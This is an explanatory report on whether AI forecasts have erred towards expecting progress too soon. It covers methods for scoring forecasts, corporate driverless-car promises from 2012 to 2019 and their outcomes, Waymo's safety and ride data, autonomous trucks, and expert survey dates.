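# AI forecasts that expected too much too soon: driverless cars, household robots, physical tasks and computing costs

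## When has progress fallen short of a forecast?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are predictions of when machines will be able to do something, or of how fast a factor in their progress, such as the price of computing, will change. Company heads make them at product launches, researchers make them in surveys, and analysts build models that turn assumptions about hardware and research into dates. These forecasts have been wrong in both directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that expert dates for human-level AI moved from mid-century towards the near term within about five years, largely because systems improved faster than people had expected. Driverless cars, household robots and cheaper transistors are the usual examples of cases where progress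 was slower than expected. The question here is whether AI forecasts err mostly in one direction, particularly by underestimating progress.

Counting errors requires a definition of an error, and "the date passed and nothing happened" is an obvious but poor one.

### A date as a curve

A careful forecaster gives chances along with dates. For example, a forecaster in 2020 might give a 10% chance that a robot will be able to prune an apple orchard without help by the end of 2024, a 50% chance by the end of 2030 and a 90% chance by the end of 2045. Statisticians call the curve through these points, which starts near zero and climbs towards 100%, a cumulative distribution function. The median date is the end of 2030, by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The stated range is 2024 to 2045.

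Suppose 2030 ends with no such robot. The forecaster gave this a 50% chance, so nobody can call it a mistake. The forecast would then imply an 80% chance that the robot arrives within the next fifteen years, since 40 of the remaining 50 percentage points fall there. If 2045 also ends without one, the forecaster has more to explain, because the forecast gave that only a 10% chance. A slow miss is an outcome that arrives later than the stated range, or a trend that moves more slowly than its range. A fast miss is an outcome that arrives earlier than the stated range, such as a pruning robot in 2022, or a trend that moves faster than its range.

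A single forecast that runs past its 90% point, the date by which it gave the event a 90% chance of happening, still proves little, since events with a 10% chance do occur. If ten unrelated forecasts are all well calibrated, the chance that four or more run past their 90% points is a little over 1%. The chance that four or more run past their median dates is 83%. Good forecasting can therefore produce a long list of passed median dates.

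Most survey respondents don't give a full curve of probability over time, so researchers fit one to their answers. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked machine learning researchers for three numbers each, fitted a smooth rising curve to each person's answers, and combined the curves by taking the median of the two quantities that set their shape. Curves help with judging near misses. If a forecaster gives an event a high chance of happening by 7 July and it happens on 14 July, a simple yes-or-no score treats the forecast as badly wrong, though most people would call it close. A full curve also gives a probability for 14 July. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their curves always reach 100% eventually, so they can't represent the view of a researcher who thinks the event may never happen.

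### Promises, forecasts and inputs

Much of what people remember as failed AI forecasting consists of promises that a product would arrive by a certain year, with no probability attached. A promise differs from a forecast in its purpose, which may be to raise money or set a deadline for engineers, and in how the date is calculated. *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives an example from house building. A schedule that used a single planned length for every task ended on 10 February. But each task also had a shortest and a longest plausible length. Hanging the drywall, for example, would most likely take 4 days, but might take 3 or 6. When GAO drew lengths at random from these ranges thousands of times, the house was ready by 10 February in about 7% of the runs. A contractor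 who wanted to be 70% sure of finishing on time would have had to promise 2 March.

Of the seven indoor tasks that GAO lists, four have more room to overrun than to finish early and only one has less. Small overruns add up along a chain of tasks, so a company that adds up its most likely times and announces the total will usually be late, even if it is neither lying nor especially hopeful. We can learn more from its lateness about how companies make announcements than about what informed people believed at the time.

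Promises are also one-sided evidence. A promise to deliver "by 2020" covers every date up to 2020, so it fails if progress is slower than forecast but not if it is faster. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has published dated technology predictions since 2018 and grades them every year, most recently in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. Some of his predictions are of this type, while others have the form "no earlier than" a given year and can fail only if progress is faster than forecast. A collection of enthusiasts' promises will therefore turn up slow misses, and one of sceptics' "no earlier than" statements fast misses, whichever way forecasters in general tend to err.

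Forecasting models contain a third kind of statement. Many AI forecasts come from Monte Carlo models, which draw a random value for each uncertain input from its range, compute an answer, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the answers is the forecast. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used such a model to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system able to do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, only much faster and more cheaply. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. One version of the model extends METR's trend from a starting point of 15 minutes, with the length doubling every 4.5 months (80% range 2.5 to 9 months). Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would have to handle tasks of about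 a month and a half of work, with a range from 16 hours to two working years. Reaching that length from 15 minutes takes about 10 doublings, with a range of about 6 to 14.

Four invented draws from these two ranges show the mechanism:

| Months per doubling | Doublings needed | Months until the target |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 36 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 45 |
| 8 | 7 | 56 |
| 5 | 14 | 70 |

The full model has more parts, including a chance that the doublings speed up. For Jurkovic, it gave a median date of 2027 and an 80% range from 2025 to 2033. After considering factors outside the model, Jurkovic moved the median to 2028 and the range to 2026–2040, while Lifland settled on 2030, with a range from 2026 to beyond 2050. The forecast accompanied a scenario called *AI 2027*, and people tend to quote that year. If 2027 ends without a superhuman coder, progress will not have fallen short of either forecaster's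 range, since both extend to at least 2040.

Revising a forecast also doesn't mean that progress fell short of it. In December 2025, AI Futures (2025) announced a new model to replace this one, and it predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later. The dates in the earlier forecast were still in the future when the new model came out.

Each input to a forecast is worth checking separately, even when the final date looks sensible. Suppose that in the small model above each doubling really takes 10 months, which is outside the stated range, and that the target needs only 6 doublings. Reaching it then takes 60 months, an unremarkable result for this model, because the errors in the doubling time and the number of doublings offset each other. For a harder target 14 doublings away, nothing offsets the error in the doubling time. The model's central estimate of 4.5 months per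 doubling gives 63 months, but the true figure is 140.

Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report (2020) projected the date of human-level AI from trends in computing. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews its inputs. Cotra used several guesses at how much computation such an AI would need, and the very high and very low ones roughly cancelled out. Cotra also estimated that better algorithms would yield a gain of about 30% a year, but later data showed about 200%, and nothing offset this error. Combined with smaller errors elsewhere, it led the model to project that the effective computing power behind AI would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to about 600-fold and about 140,000-fold. Other inputs, including spending and the price of computing, were fairly close.

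Cotra had acknowledged that algorithmic progress was the least researched component of her model. Marius Hobbhahn, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, objected that the model used single values for core inputs that should have been ranges, which made the forecast too confident. Ranges would also have allowed a proper sensitivity analysis, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asks for in its *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997). In such an analysis, the analyst ranks the inputs by how much each contributes to the uncertainty of the answer. Algorithmic progress would probably have ranked near the top. The EPA also asks analysts to account for inputs that move together, because errors in linked inputs tend to add up, while errors in independent ones partly cancel.

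Errors are easier to study in forecasts of inputs, such as the price of computing in 2025, because the actual figures are already known. A forecast about the 2050s can't be checked for decades.

### What exactly has to happen

In the orchard example, suppose a company films a robot pruning one row of trees in 2023. By 2028 a top laboratory could build a robot that manages a whole orchard, growers can buy one in 2033, and most large orchards have one in 2047. If the forecast range was 2024 to 2045, the film came earlier than forecast (a fast miss), wide use came later (a slow miss), and laboratory feasibility and sale fell within the range. If the forecast said only "robots will prune orchards", the forecaster and a critic could each judge it by whichever of these results suited them.

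Surveys of AI researchers have used different tests for when a task counts as done, and the choice affects how their forecasts compare. A 2016 survey asked when various tasks would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. Zhang and colleagues repeated many of the questions in 2019, but asked when each task would be achieved and made public, because outsiders can check that. This condition is stricter, since a laboratory may be able to do a task but never do it. So where the 2019 answers were earlier than the 2016 ones, the researchers must have grown more optimistic, but the change of wording could explain the later answers.

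In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) judged which milestones were feasible by what laboratories had publicly done, and warned that this probably undercounts the milestones met. An undercount makes the surveyed researchers look too optimistic. Some of the cases where progress seemed slower than forecast are likely to be tasks that nobody with the means had tried.

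The wait between a working system and its wide use can be much longer. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when it has measurable effects on society. They cite American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. Software can spread faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so AI won't necessarily take as long. But a machine that somebody must manufacture, insure and repair will probably spread at a pace closer to the electric motor's than to a chatbot's. Given the distinction between capability and effects, a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

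### Scoring a record

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Weather forecasters could test their calibration early on because they found out within hours whether it had rained. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) compared 85 rain forecasts with what followed. It rained half the time when the forecast chance was 80% or more, and 29% of the time when the chance was between 40% and 59%. The forecasters had overestimated the chance of rain at nearly every level.

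Brier also proposed what is now called the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better. If a forecaster gave four robot milestones chances of 90%, 60%, 50% and 20%, and only the 90% one came about in time, the squared gaps would be 0.01, 0.36, 0.25 and 0.04, for a score of 0.165. Levermore's yardsticks are 0 for perfect foresight, 0.25 for answering 50% every time, and 0.33 for guessing at random. Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice as large.

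By these measures, the robot forecaster did fairly well. But the four probabilities add up to 2.2 expected milestones, and only one was reached. A good Brier score can hide a consistent bias toward expecting too much or too little, because squaring removes the sign of an error. A 90% forecast for something that fails scores 0.81, the same as a 10% forecast for something that succeeds.

Forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. Brier works through a sample of ten forecasts in which it rained three times. Someone who had said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts wouldn't have helped anyone tell the rainy occasions from the dry ones. On today's scale, where lower is better, that person would have scored 0.21, compared with about 0.1 for the actual forecasts.

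The simplest way to test whether forecasters tend to expect progress too soon or too late is to compare the number of fast misses, where a milestone arrives before the forecast range, with the number of slow misses, where it arrives after. If the ranges run from a 10% to a 90% chance, calibrated forecasters should produce each kind of miss about one time in ten, and a large surplus of either would suggest a bias. But Sarma and colleagues note that the field has few resolved forecasts, meaning forecasts whose outcome is known, and early arrivals can be counted years before late ones. The resolved cases are also far from independent. One advance in language models may bring a dozen surveyed milestones forward together, and twelve fast misses with a single cause are much weaker evidence than twelve with separate causes.

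## What was promised for driverless cars, and what has arrived?

During the 2010s, carmakers, technology companies and ride-hailing companies announced launch years for driverless cars, and nearly all of those years passed without the promised product. But as of late 2026, cars with nobody at the wheel carry passengers in many American and Chinese cities. Whether this fulfils the old promises depends partly on what kind of driverless car each company meant.

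### Levels of automation

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group that insurers fund, explains four of SAE's levels in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026):

- **Level 2:** the car steers and controls its speed, but a human must stay alert and be ready to take over at any moment. Many cars on sale have such a system. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is one.
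- **Level 3:** in specified conditions the human can stop supervising, but must stay in the driver's seat and take over when the car asks.
- **Level 4:** the car does all the driving with no human supervision, but only under certain conditions, for example within one part of a city.
- **Level 5:** the car drives itself under all conditions. No such car exists yet.

A Level 4 taxi is driverless in the ordinary sense, since its front seats can be empty, but it cannot drive itself everywhere. Public forecasts often did not distinguish between levels of autonomy. In 2016, for example, Business Insider predicted 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, including cars with only partial autonomy.

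### Ten promises and their deadlines

The table lists ten promises made from 2012 to 2019 and the occasion for each. A 2021 Gizmodo article on failed predictions covers several of them, including those from Baidu, Lyft and Honda.

| Speaker | Date and occasion | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | September 2012, signing of California's driverless-car law | Ordinary people will be able to use driverless cars within five years | 2017 | Some Phoenix residents rode with safety drivers from 2017; driverless public service from 2020 |
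| Wang Jin, Baidu | 2015 | Baidu will sell driverless cars to Chinese consumers | 2020 | Missed; Baidu runs driverless taxis instead |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | December 2015, interview with Fortune | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | End of 2017 | Owners must still supervise their cars |
| Mark Fields, Ford | August 2016, company announcement | A Level 4 car with no steering wheel or pedals, in high volume, for ride services | 2021 | Never launched |
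| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016, essay on Medium | Most Lyft trips will be in fully autonomous cars "within five years" | 2021 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | October 2016, press call | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed; an owner reported a supervised coast-to-coast trip without interventions around the end of 2025 |
| Honda | June 2017, briefing for journalists | A Level 3 car for highways | 2020 | On the road in March 2021 |
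| General Motors (GM), owner of Cruise | November 2017, investor presentation | Robotaxis at commercial scale in dense cities | 2019 | Paid driverless rides in San Francisco from 2022; GM disbanded Cruise in December 2024 |
| Waymo and Jaguar Land Rover | March 2018, joint announcement | Up to 20,000 cars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | Just over 500,000 trips a week |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019, investor event | More than a million robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | First small pilot in June 2025 |

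On a strict reading, all ten forecasts expected too much too soon. They are not a random sample, because people who compile such lists look for failures. Even so, the list includes most of the companies that led the field at the time.

Honda promised the least and came closest, delivering about three months late. Its system was even narrower than promised. It drives only in slow, congested expressway traffic, and Honda leased just 100 of the cars, all in Japan. Brin's promise, which came next closest, required only that ordinary people could ride, and on the strict reading it came true three years late. Ford, GM, Lyft and Waymo promised driverless cars in large numbers, and none has reached the scale it described. Musk's first promise and Wang's were for cars people could own, which nobody sells yet.

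Better forecasts were available at the time. A 2017 report by the consulting firm McKinsey, quoted by Gizmodo, predicted that Level 4 vehicles would appear within about five years, at first only in particular places and for particular uses. It said that proving them safe might take years because engineers would have to expose them to many uncommon situations. Waymo opened its Phoenix service in 2020, inside a limited area, and has gradually added cities since.

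The companies mostly blamed their delays on the difficulty of the problem. In February 2018 Musk told investors that Tesla could have made the coast-to-coast drive, but only by writing code specialised for that one route. He wrote in 2021 that he had not expected general self-driving to be so hard. Jim Hackett, then head of Ford, said in 2019 that the company had overestimated how soon autonomous vehicles would arrive. Ford later postponed its launch to 2022, citing the pandemic, and then abandoned it, saying that profitable driverless fleets were a long way off. Cruise put off its 2019 launch to do more testing. GM suspended Cruise's operations in late 2023, after one of the cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. Brooks writes that Cruise had not been entirely open about its safety problems. When GM later closed the business, it cited the time and money needed to expand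 and the growing competition.

These explanations came after the fact, from people with reasons to protect their companies. They support the view that engineers underestimated how many rare situations a car has to handle, but they can't show whether the executives believed the dates they gave.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, runs the largest American robotaxi service. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company was giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists 13 operating areas, while *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*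 (Potter) lists 15 metropolitan areas.

The weekly total is Waymo's own figure, but ride counts published by California's regulator support it. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. That would be roughly 70% of the national total, which is plausible because two of Waymo's three biggest markets are in California. September's rides were up 50% from a year earlier, though the weekly rate was only about 8% above its previous peak in April.

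Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's comparison with people driving in the same cities shows that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes per million miles (0.67 against 3.77) and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone (0.01 against 0.21).

Waymo estimates human crash rates from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are missing from police records. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%.

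Waymo's advantage also depends on the type of crash. At intersections, its cars were in 15 injury crashes, while human drivers covering the same distance would have been in about 404. For rear-end collisions, the figures were 88 and 169. The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, and a careful driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

IIHS reached a similar result with a different method. Its researchers removed duplicates from the crash reports that companies had filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024, and kept only crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have called the police. This left 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers for all such crashes and 81% lower for injury crashes. For all such crashes, Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco,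 but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Two methods give nearly the same figure for injury crashes, which is good evidence that Waymo's cars have been safer than human drivers on city streets. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from older miles may be of little use in judging the cars on the road today.

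Neither result establishes how safe the cars are on freeways. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. In May 2026 it stopped all freeway rides after its cars drove into construction zones. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such cases. It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.

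California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them on 11 November. Waymo, which says there were no injuries or collisions, then paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including those outside California. City-street service continued. At the end of November, Carscoops reported two further Waymo safety recalls, one of which still had no fix.

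Construction zones are a good example of the uncommon situations McKinsey had in mind. Waymo's cars kept driving into them after the company made corrections in the spring, even though its cars had by then driven hundreds of millions of miles.

Tesla's driverless service is much smaller than Waymo's. In July 2025 Musk said it would be available to half the US population by the end of that year. The Standard reports that a year later it had reached only a handful of cities beyond Austin, often just their outlying areas. Tesla's update for the second quarter of 2026, quoted by EVwire, lists six metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida where cars run without a safety driver, and the San Francisco Bay Area, where they still have one. In September the company began carrying Austin passengers in the Cybercab, a car it designed for the purpose. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (Su Yang, 2026), a report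 on Tesla's third-quarter results, puts its total driverless distance at nearly 3.2 million kilometres, or about 2 million miles. That is less than 1% of what Waymo had driven by June, though Tesla's total is growing quickly.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, opened free public rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco in late 2025. In January 2026, Brooks ranked it a very distant second to Waymo. The Chinese services are far larger than either Zoox or Tesla. Baidu's Apollo Go reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides in a single week in October 2025, and Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in several Chinese cities. Looking only at American companies therefore understates how far robotaxis have spread.

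### Waymo's million trips a day

Waymo's promise is the easiest of the ten to check with numbers. In *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (2018), Waymo said it would add up to 20,000 Jaguar I-PACE electric cars to its fleet "in the next few years", enough for about a million trips in a typical day. Jaguar Land Rover (2018) said the cars would join the driverless fleet from 2020, and that up to 20,000 would follow in the first two years of production. The deadline was therefore the end of 2022 at the latest.

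The figure of a million rides a day described capacity. Jaguar Land Rover called it "potential", and John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, described it as what the fleet could theoretically provide (Fortune, 2018). Waymo never said that a million people a day would want a ride, so comparing the figure with actual rides is a little harsh, but the company has not come close to that capacity either.

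Waymo provides half a million rides a week, or about 71,400 a day, which is 7% of its target of a million a day. It was due to reach that target by the end of 2022, so it is four years late so far.

How late the promise comes true depends on how fast Waymo grows. If its total kept rising by 50% a year, as its California rides did in the year to September, it would pass a million rides a day in 2033. If it doubled every year, it would get there in late 2030. The promise would then be eight to eleven years late. Neither rate is certain to hold, and slow growth in California since April suggests that 50% could be too high.

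The shortfall is in both the number of cars and the number of trips each car makes. A million trips a day from 20,000 cars means 50 trips per car, or one every 29 minutes around the clock. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall that covered 3,067 cars, most or all of its fleet, when it was giving around 450,000 rides a week, or about 21 trips per car per day. At that rate, even 20,000 cars would provide only about 420,000 trips a day.

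Empty driving is one reason 50 trips a day was unrealistic. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 and gave 4.08 million rides, which averaged about 8.2 miles of driving per ride. Passengers were on board for about half of that distance, and for the rest the cars were on their way to a pickup or had no ride assigned. At this ratio, 50 rides a day would require more than 400 miles of driving, well beyond what an I-PACE can drive on one charge.

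### Do taxis with remote helpers count?

Some critics say that even Waymo has not delivered what people were promised. Brooks argues that the meaning of "self-driving car" has shifted. It used to mean a car that could operate with no driver on board and no remote driver, and many people imagined a family car that would take them wherever they asked. Today it mostly means a taxi service without a driver in the car. Reimer also objects to the label, telling Sataua that "it is not autonomous driving" because of the people working behind the scenes.

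When a Waymo car's software can't determine what to do, the car can stop and request advice from a remote worker. Other workers clean and charge the cars, and Waymo pays gig workers around $20 to fix small physical problems, such as a door that a passenger has left open.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a weakness in this arrangement. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer. Waiting cars blocked intersections, and Waymo suspended service in the area. Brooks worries that an earthquake would cause the same problem on a larger scale, and could also cut the phone network that the staff rely on.

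In California, Waymo recorded 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, which is about 4 for every 100 rides, or one every 206 miles. If each stop took five minutes of a worker's time, which is a guess, the total would be about 147 hours of work a day, enough to keep six people busy around the clock. A human-driven taxi service giving the same 44,000 rides a day would need thousands of drivers.

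On this evidence the cars do nearly all of the driving. Brooks's older definition rules out steering a car remotely, and giving advice to a stopped car falls some way short of that. His stronger point concerns reliability and cost. The service depends on having enough people available when many cars get stuck at once, and the need for help isn't obviously falling, since Hubbard finds 4.9 assistance stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether these businesses make money.

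Whether a promise has been kept also depends on who made it. Waymo, Ford and GM promised taxi or ride services from the start, and a city taxi that occasionally needs human advice fits that description. Waymo delivered this kind of service but fell short on scale and timing. Ford and GM dropped out. The complaint that the definition has shifted applies better to Tesla and Baidu, which promised cars for private buyers.

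Elon Musk said in 2015 that complete autonomy was about two years away. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that in October 2026 Tesla was promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the following year. Tesla has 1.74 million active subscriptions to its supervised system, which still requires drivers to watch the road.

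## Did driverless-vehicle forecasts that gave probabilities do better?

Forecasts that gave probabilities have so far done better than companies' promises. Companies promised driverless vehicles by dates that have nearly all passed, but a promise is weak evidence of what informed people believed. Machine learning researchers gave probabilities in surveys in 2016 and 2019, and they typically expected driverless vehicles later than the boldest executives did. One of their median dates, for truck driving, passed in mid-2026, but none of their typical ranges has ended.

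### Truck driving in the 2016 survey

In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, conducted in May and June of that year, some of the machine learning researchers estimated when machines would be able to do particular jobs. Half of this group said how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For truck driving, their median answers were 5, 10 and 20 years, or mid-2021, mid-2026 and mid-2036. The other half gave median chances of 50%, 75% and 95% that machines would be able to drive trucks within 10, 20 and 50 years.

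The two groups therefore agreed on the median date. That is unusual, because people who estimate chances for set years generally give later forecasts than people who estimate years for set chances. The groups did differ about later years. The first group's figures imply a 10% chance that machines still can't drive trucks in mid-2036, and the second group's imply a 25% chance.

Truck driving also had the earliest forecast of the four named occupations, ahead of retail sales, surgery and AI research. It looked like a good candidate because the work seems well defined, mostly driving down a highway along a known route (Paxton, 2026, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*).

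The survey set a high standard for performance, requiring machines to do the work "better and more cheaply than human workers", without human help. But the organisers told respondents to consider whether such machines were feasible, not whether they would be adopted, so the forecast could come true before haulage companies bought any driverless trucks. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the occupation questions in 2022 and 2023. Their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, explains that an occupation counts once somebody could build machines that meet the standard.

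### Driverless trucks in late 2026

Driverless trucks carry commercial freight on American highways. Aurora, the company furthest along, had driven 440,000 miles with its autonomous trucks by June 2026, according to Paxton. In July it began using a second generation of trucks, whose hardware is cheaper and designed to last a million miles, as Lockridge (2026) reports in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*. In October, Herger (2026) still described driverless trucks on public roads as "a rarity" in *Aurora Driverless Tractor Trailer on I-45*.

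Kodiak, a competitor, hasn't reached that stage on highways. In September, its trucks were completing trips between Dallas and Houston without the safety observer taking control, but the observer was still on board, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). Kodiak AI (2026) said that month that it was on track to launch a driverless long-haul service by the end of the year, and that its safety case, the documented argument that the trucks are safe enough, was 93% ready. As of 1 December, it had not yet launched the service, according to Fisher's *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight* (2026).

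California is further behind. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that Aurora and Kodiak received the state's first permits to test autonomous trucks in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed. The lawsuit matters for adoption, but not for whether the trucks meet the survey's standard.

These trucks haven't driven far enough to show whether they drive better than people. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a human driver would average between one and two in 440,000 miles, and would have none about one time in five. Highway driving usually involves fewer crashes per mile than city driving, so even a perfect record over this distance is less informative than those figures suggest.

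The evidence on cost is a little better, though most of it is plans. 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese financial portal's report on Aurora's second quarter, gives revenue of $2 million and a net loss of $270 million. Young technology companies spend much of their money on development, so we can't work out from the loss what it costs to run one more truck. Aurora's target prices are more useful. It aims to earn more than $2 a mile when it provides the whole haulage service, and more than $0.85 a mile when the customer owns the truck and subscribes to the driving system.

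Aurora planned to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, earning about $80 million a year from the full service, or $400,000 per truck. At $2 a mile, each truck would have to cover about 200,000 miles a year, or nearly 550 miles every day. At 60 miles an hour, that is about nine hours of driving every day of the year, which is more than one person would do. A truck that kept to this schedule could therefore save a haulage company more than one driver's wages. At $0.85 a mile, the subscription for the same distance would cost $170,000 a year.

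Driverless trucks could therefore become cheaper than human drivers if they are busy enough, but Aurora hasn't shown that it can keep a large fleet this busy. Two hundred trucks on that schedule would drive 440,000 miles, the company's total to June, in about four days. Aurora's second-quarter revenue came in at a rate of about $8 million a year, a tenth of the planned $80 million. Prices also don't show whether driverless trucks are cheaper to run, because a company can use investors' money to charge less than a trip costs.

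Customers and suppliers are at least planning for growth. Hirschbach Motor Lines, a large carrier, signed a memorandum of understanding in April to add 500 Aurora-equipped trucks to its fleet in 2027 and 2028. Roush, the engineering company that fits out the trucks, aims to produce them at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

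The driverless services cover selected long-distance routes, but truck drivers also work in cities, and many reverse into cramped yards, secure loads and deal with breakdowns. By the survey's wording, truck driving as an occupation has probably not become automatable yet. Someone who counts only long highway runs and accepts Aurora's cost targets could argue that automation became feasible in 2026, almost exactly on the median date. Either reading is consistent with the range that ends in 2036.

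### Why the truck-driving date moved later

Grace and colleagues report that researchers who answered the same question in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for truck driving than researchers did in 2016. The 2023 date fell between the 2016 and 2022 dates.

The delay may partly be an admission that the first forecast was too optimistic, but some of it would have appeared even if nobody had changed their mind about how hard the problem was. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance by 2026 is counting the chance that it happens in 2018 or 2021. Once those years pass without the event, the forecaster has to spread the probability over the years that remain.

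The size of this effect can be estimated by drawing straight lines between the 2016 answers of 5, 10 and 20 years. This gives an 18% chance that machines would be able to do the job by mid-2022, six years later. Machines couldn't do it by then, so the remaining 82% falls after that date, and half of it falls before late 2028. The median should therefore have moved from mid-2026 to late 2028, even with no other new information. The same calculation today gives a median of about the end of 2032. For the researchers who estimated chances for set years, whose curve rises more slowly, it gives 2037.

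So a survey date that slips by two years over six years isn't evidence of a mistake. A date that slips by a full year every year would be more worrying, because it would suggest that respondents always answer "about ten years".

There is a hint of this habit in the next survey.

### The 2019 question about autonomous vehicles

In autumn 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked when an autonomous vehicle would drive better than the median human driver, on both safety and efficiency, in many different conditions. The survey's stricter test also applied to this question, so someone had to achieve this publicly for it to count.

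Eighteen researchers estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of good driving in general. Their median answers were 5, 10 and 20 years, the same as for truck driving in 2016. The two questions differ, and the second survey's stricter condition would push its dates back. Still, one group in 2016 gave the whole job of a truck driver a 50% chance of being automated within ten years, and three years later another group gave good driving in general the same chance over the same period. The answers are also round numbers, so they are probably rough estimates.

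Another 23 researchers gave probabilities for fixed periods. Their median answers were 1% within one year, 20% within five and 70% within ten. This group was the more optimistic of the two, although asking this way usually produces less optimistic answers. The samples are small enough that this could be chance. The choice of periods may also have contributed, since Zhang and colleagues asked about 1, 5 and 10 years, while the 2016 survey asked about 10, 20 and 50. People may give ten years a high probability when it is the longest option.

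Waymo's robotaxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. But California bars them from its freeways, and they serve only selected metropolitan areas, so it is hard to say they meet the description's requirement of a wide range of driving conditions. A reader who thinks ordinary traffic in several large cities is enough might disagree.

Whether Waymo's record counts as reaching the milestone doesn't affect the score much. The first group's figures imply a roughly 28% chance that the milestone would have been reached by now, about seven years after the survey, and the second group's imply about 42%. Neither forecast did badly if the milestone hasn't been reached. If Waymo's record does count, it was reached a little before the median date.

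| Forecast | Form of question | Early points | Median date | Latest point given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver, 2016 | Years for set chances | 10% by mid-2021 | Mid-2026 | 90% by mid-2036 | Median passed, range still open |
| Truck driver, 2016 | Chances for set years | None before the median | Mid-2026 | 95% by mid-2066 | Median passed, range still open |
| Autonomous vehicle, 2019 | Years for set chances | 10% by autumn 2024 | Autumn 2029 | 90% by autumn 2039 | Neither passed |
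| Autonomous vehicle, 2019 | Chances for set years | 1% by autumn 2020, 20% by autumn 2024 | About autumn 2027 | 70% by autumn 2029 | Neither passed |

The 2027 date comes from drawing a straight line between the 20% and 70% answers.

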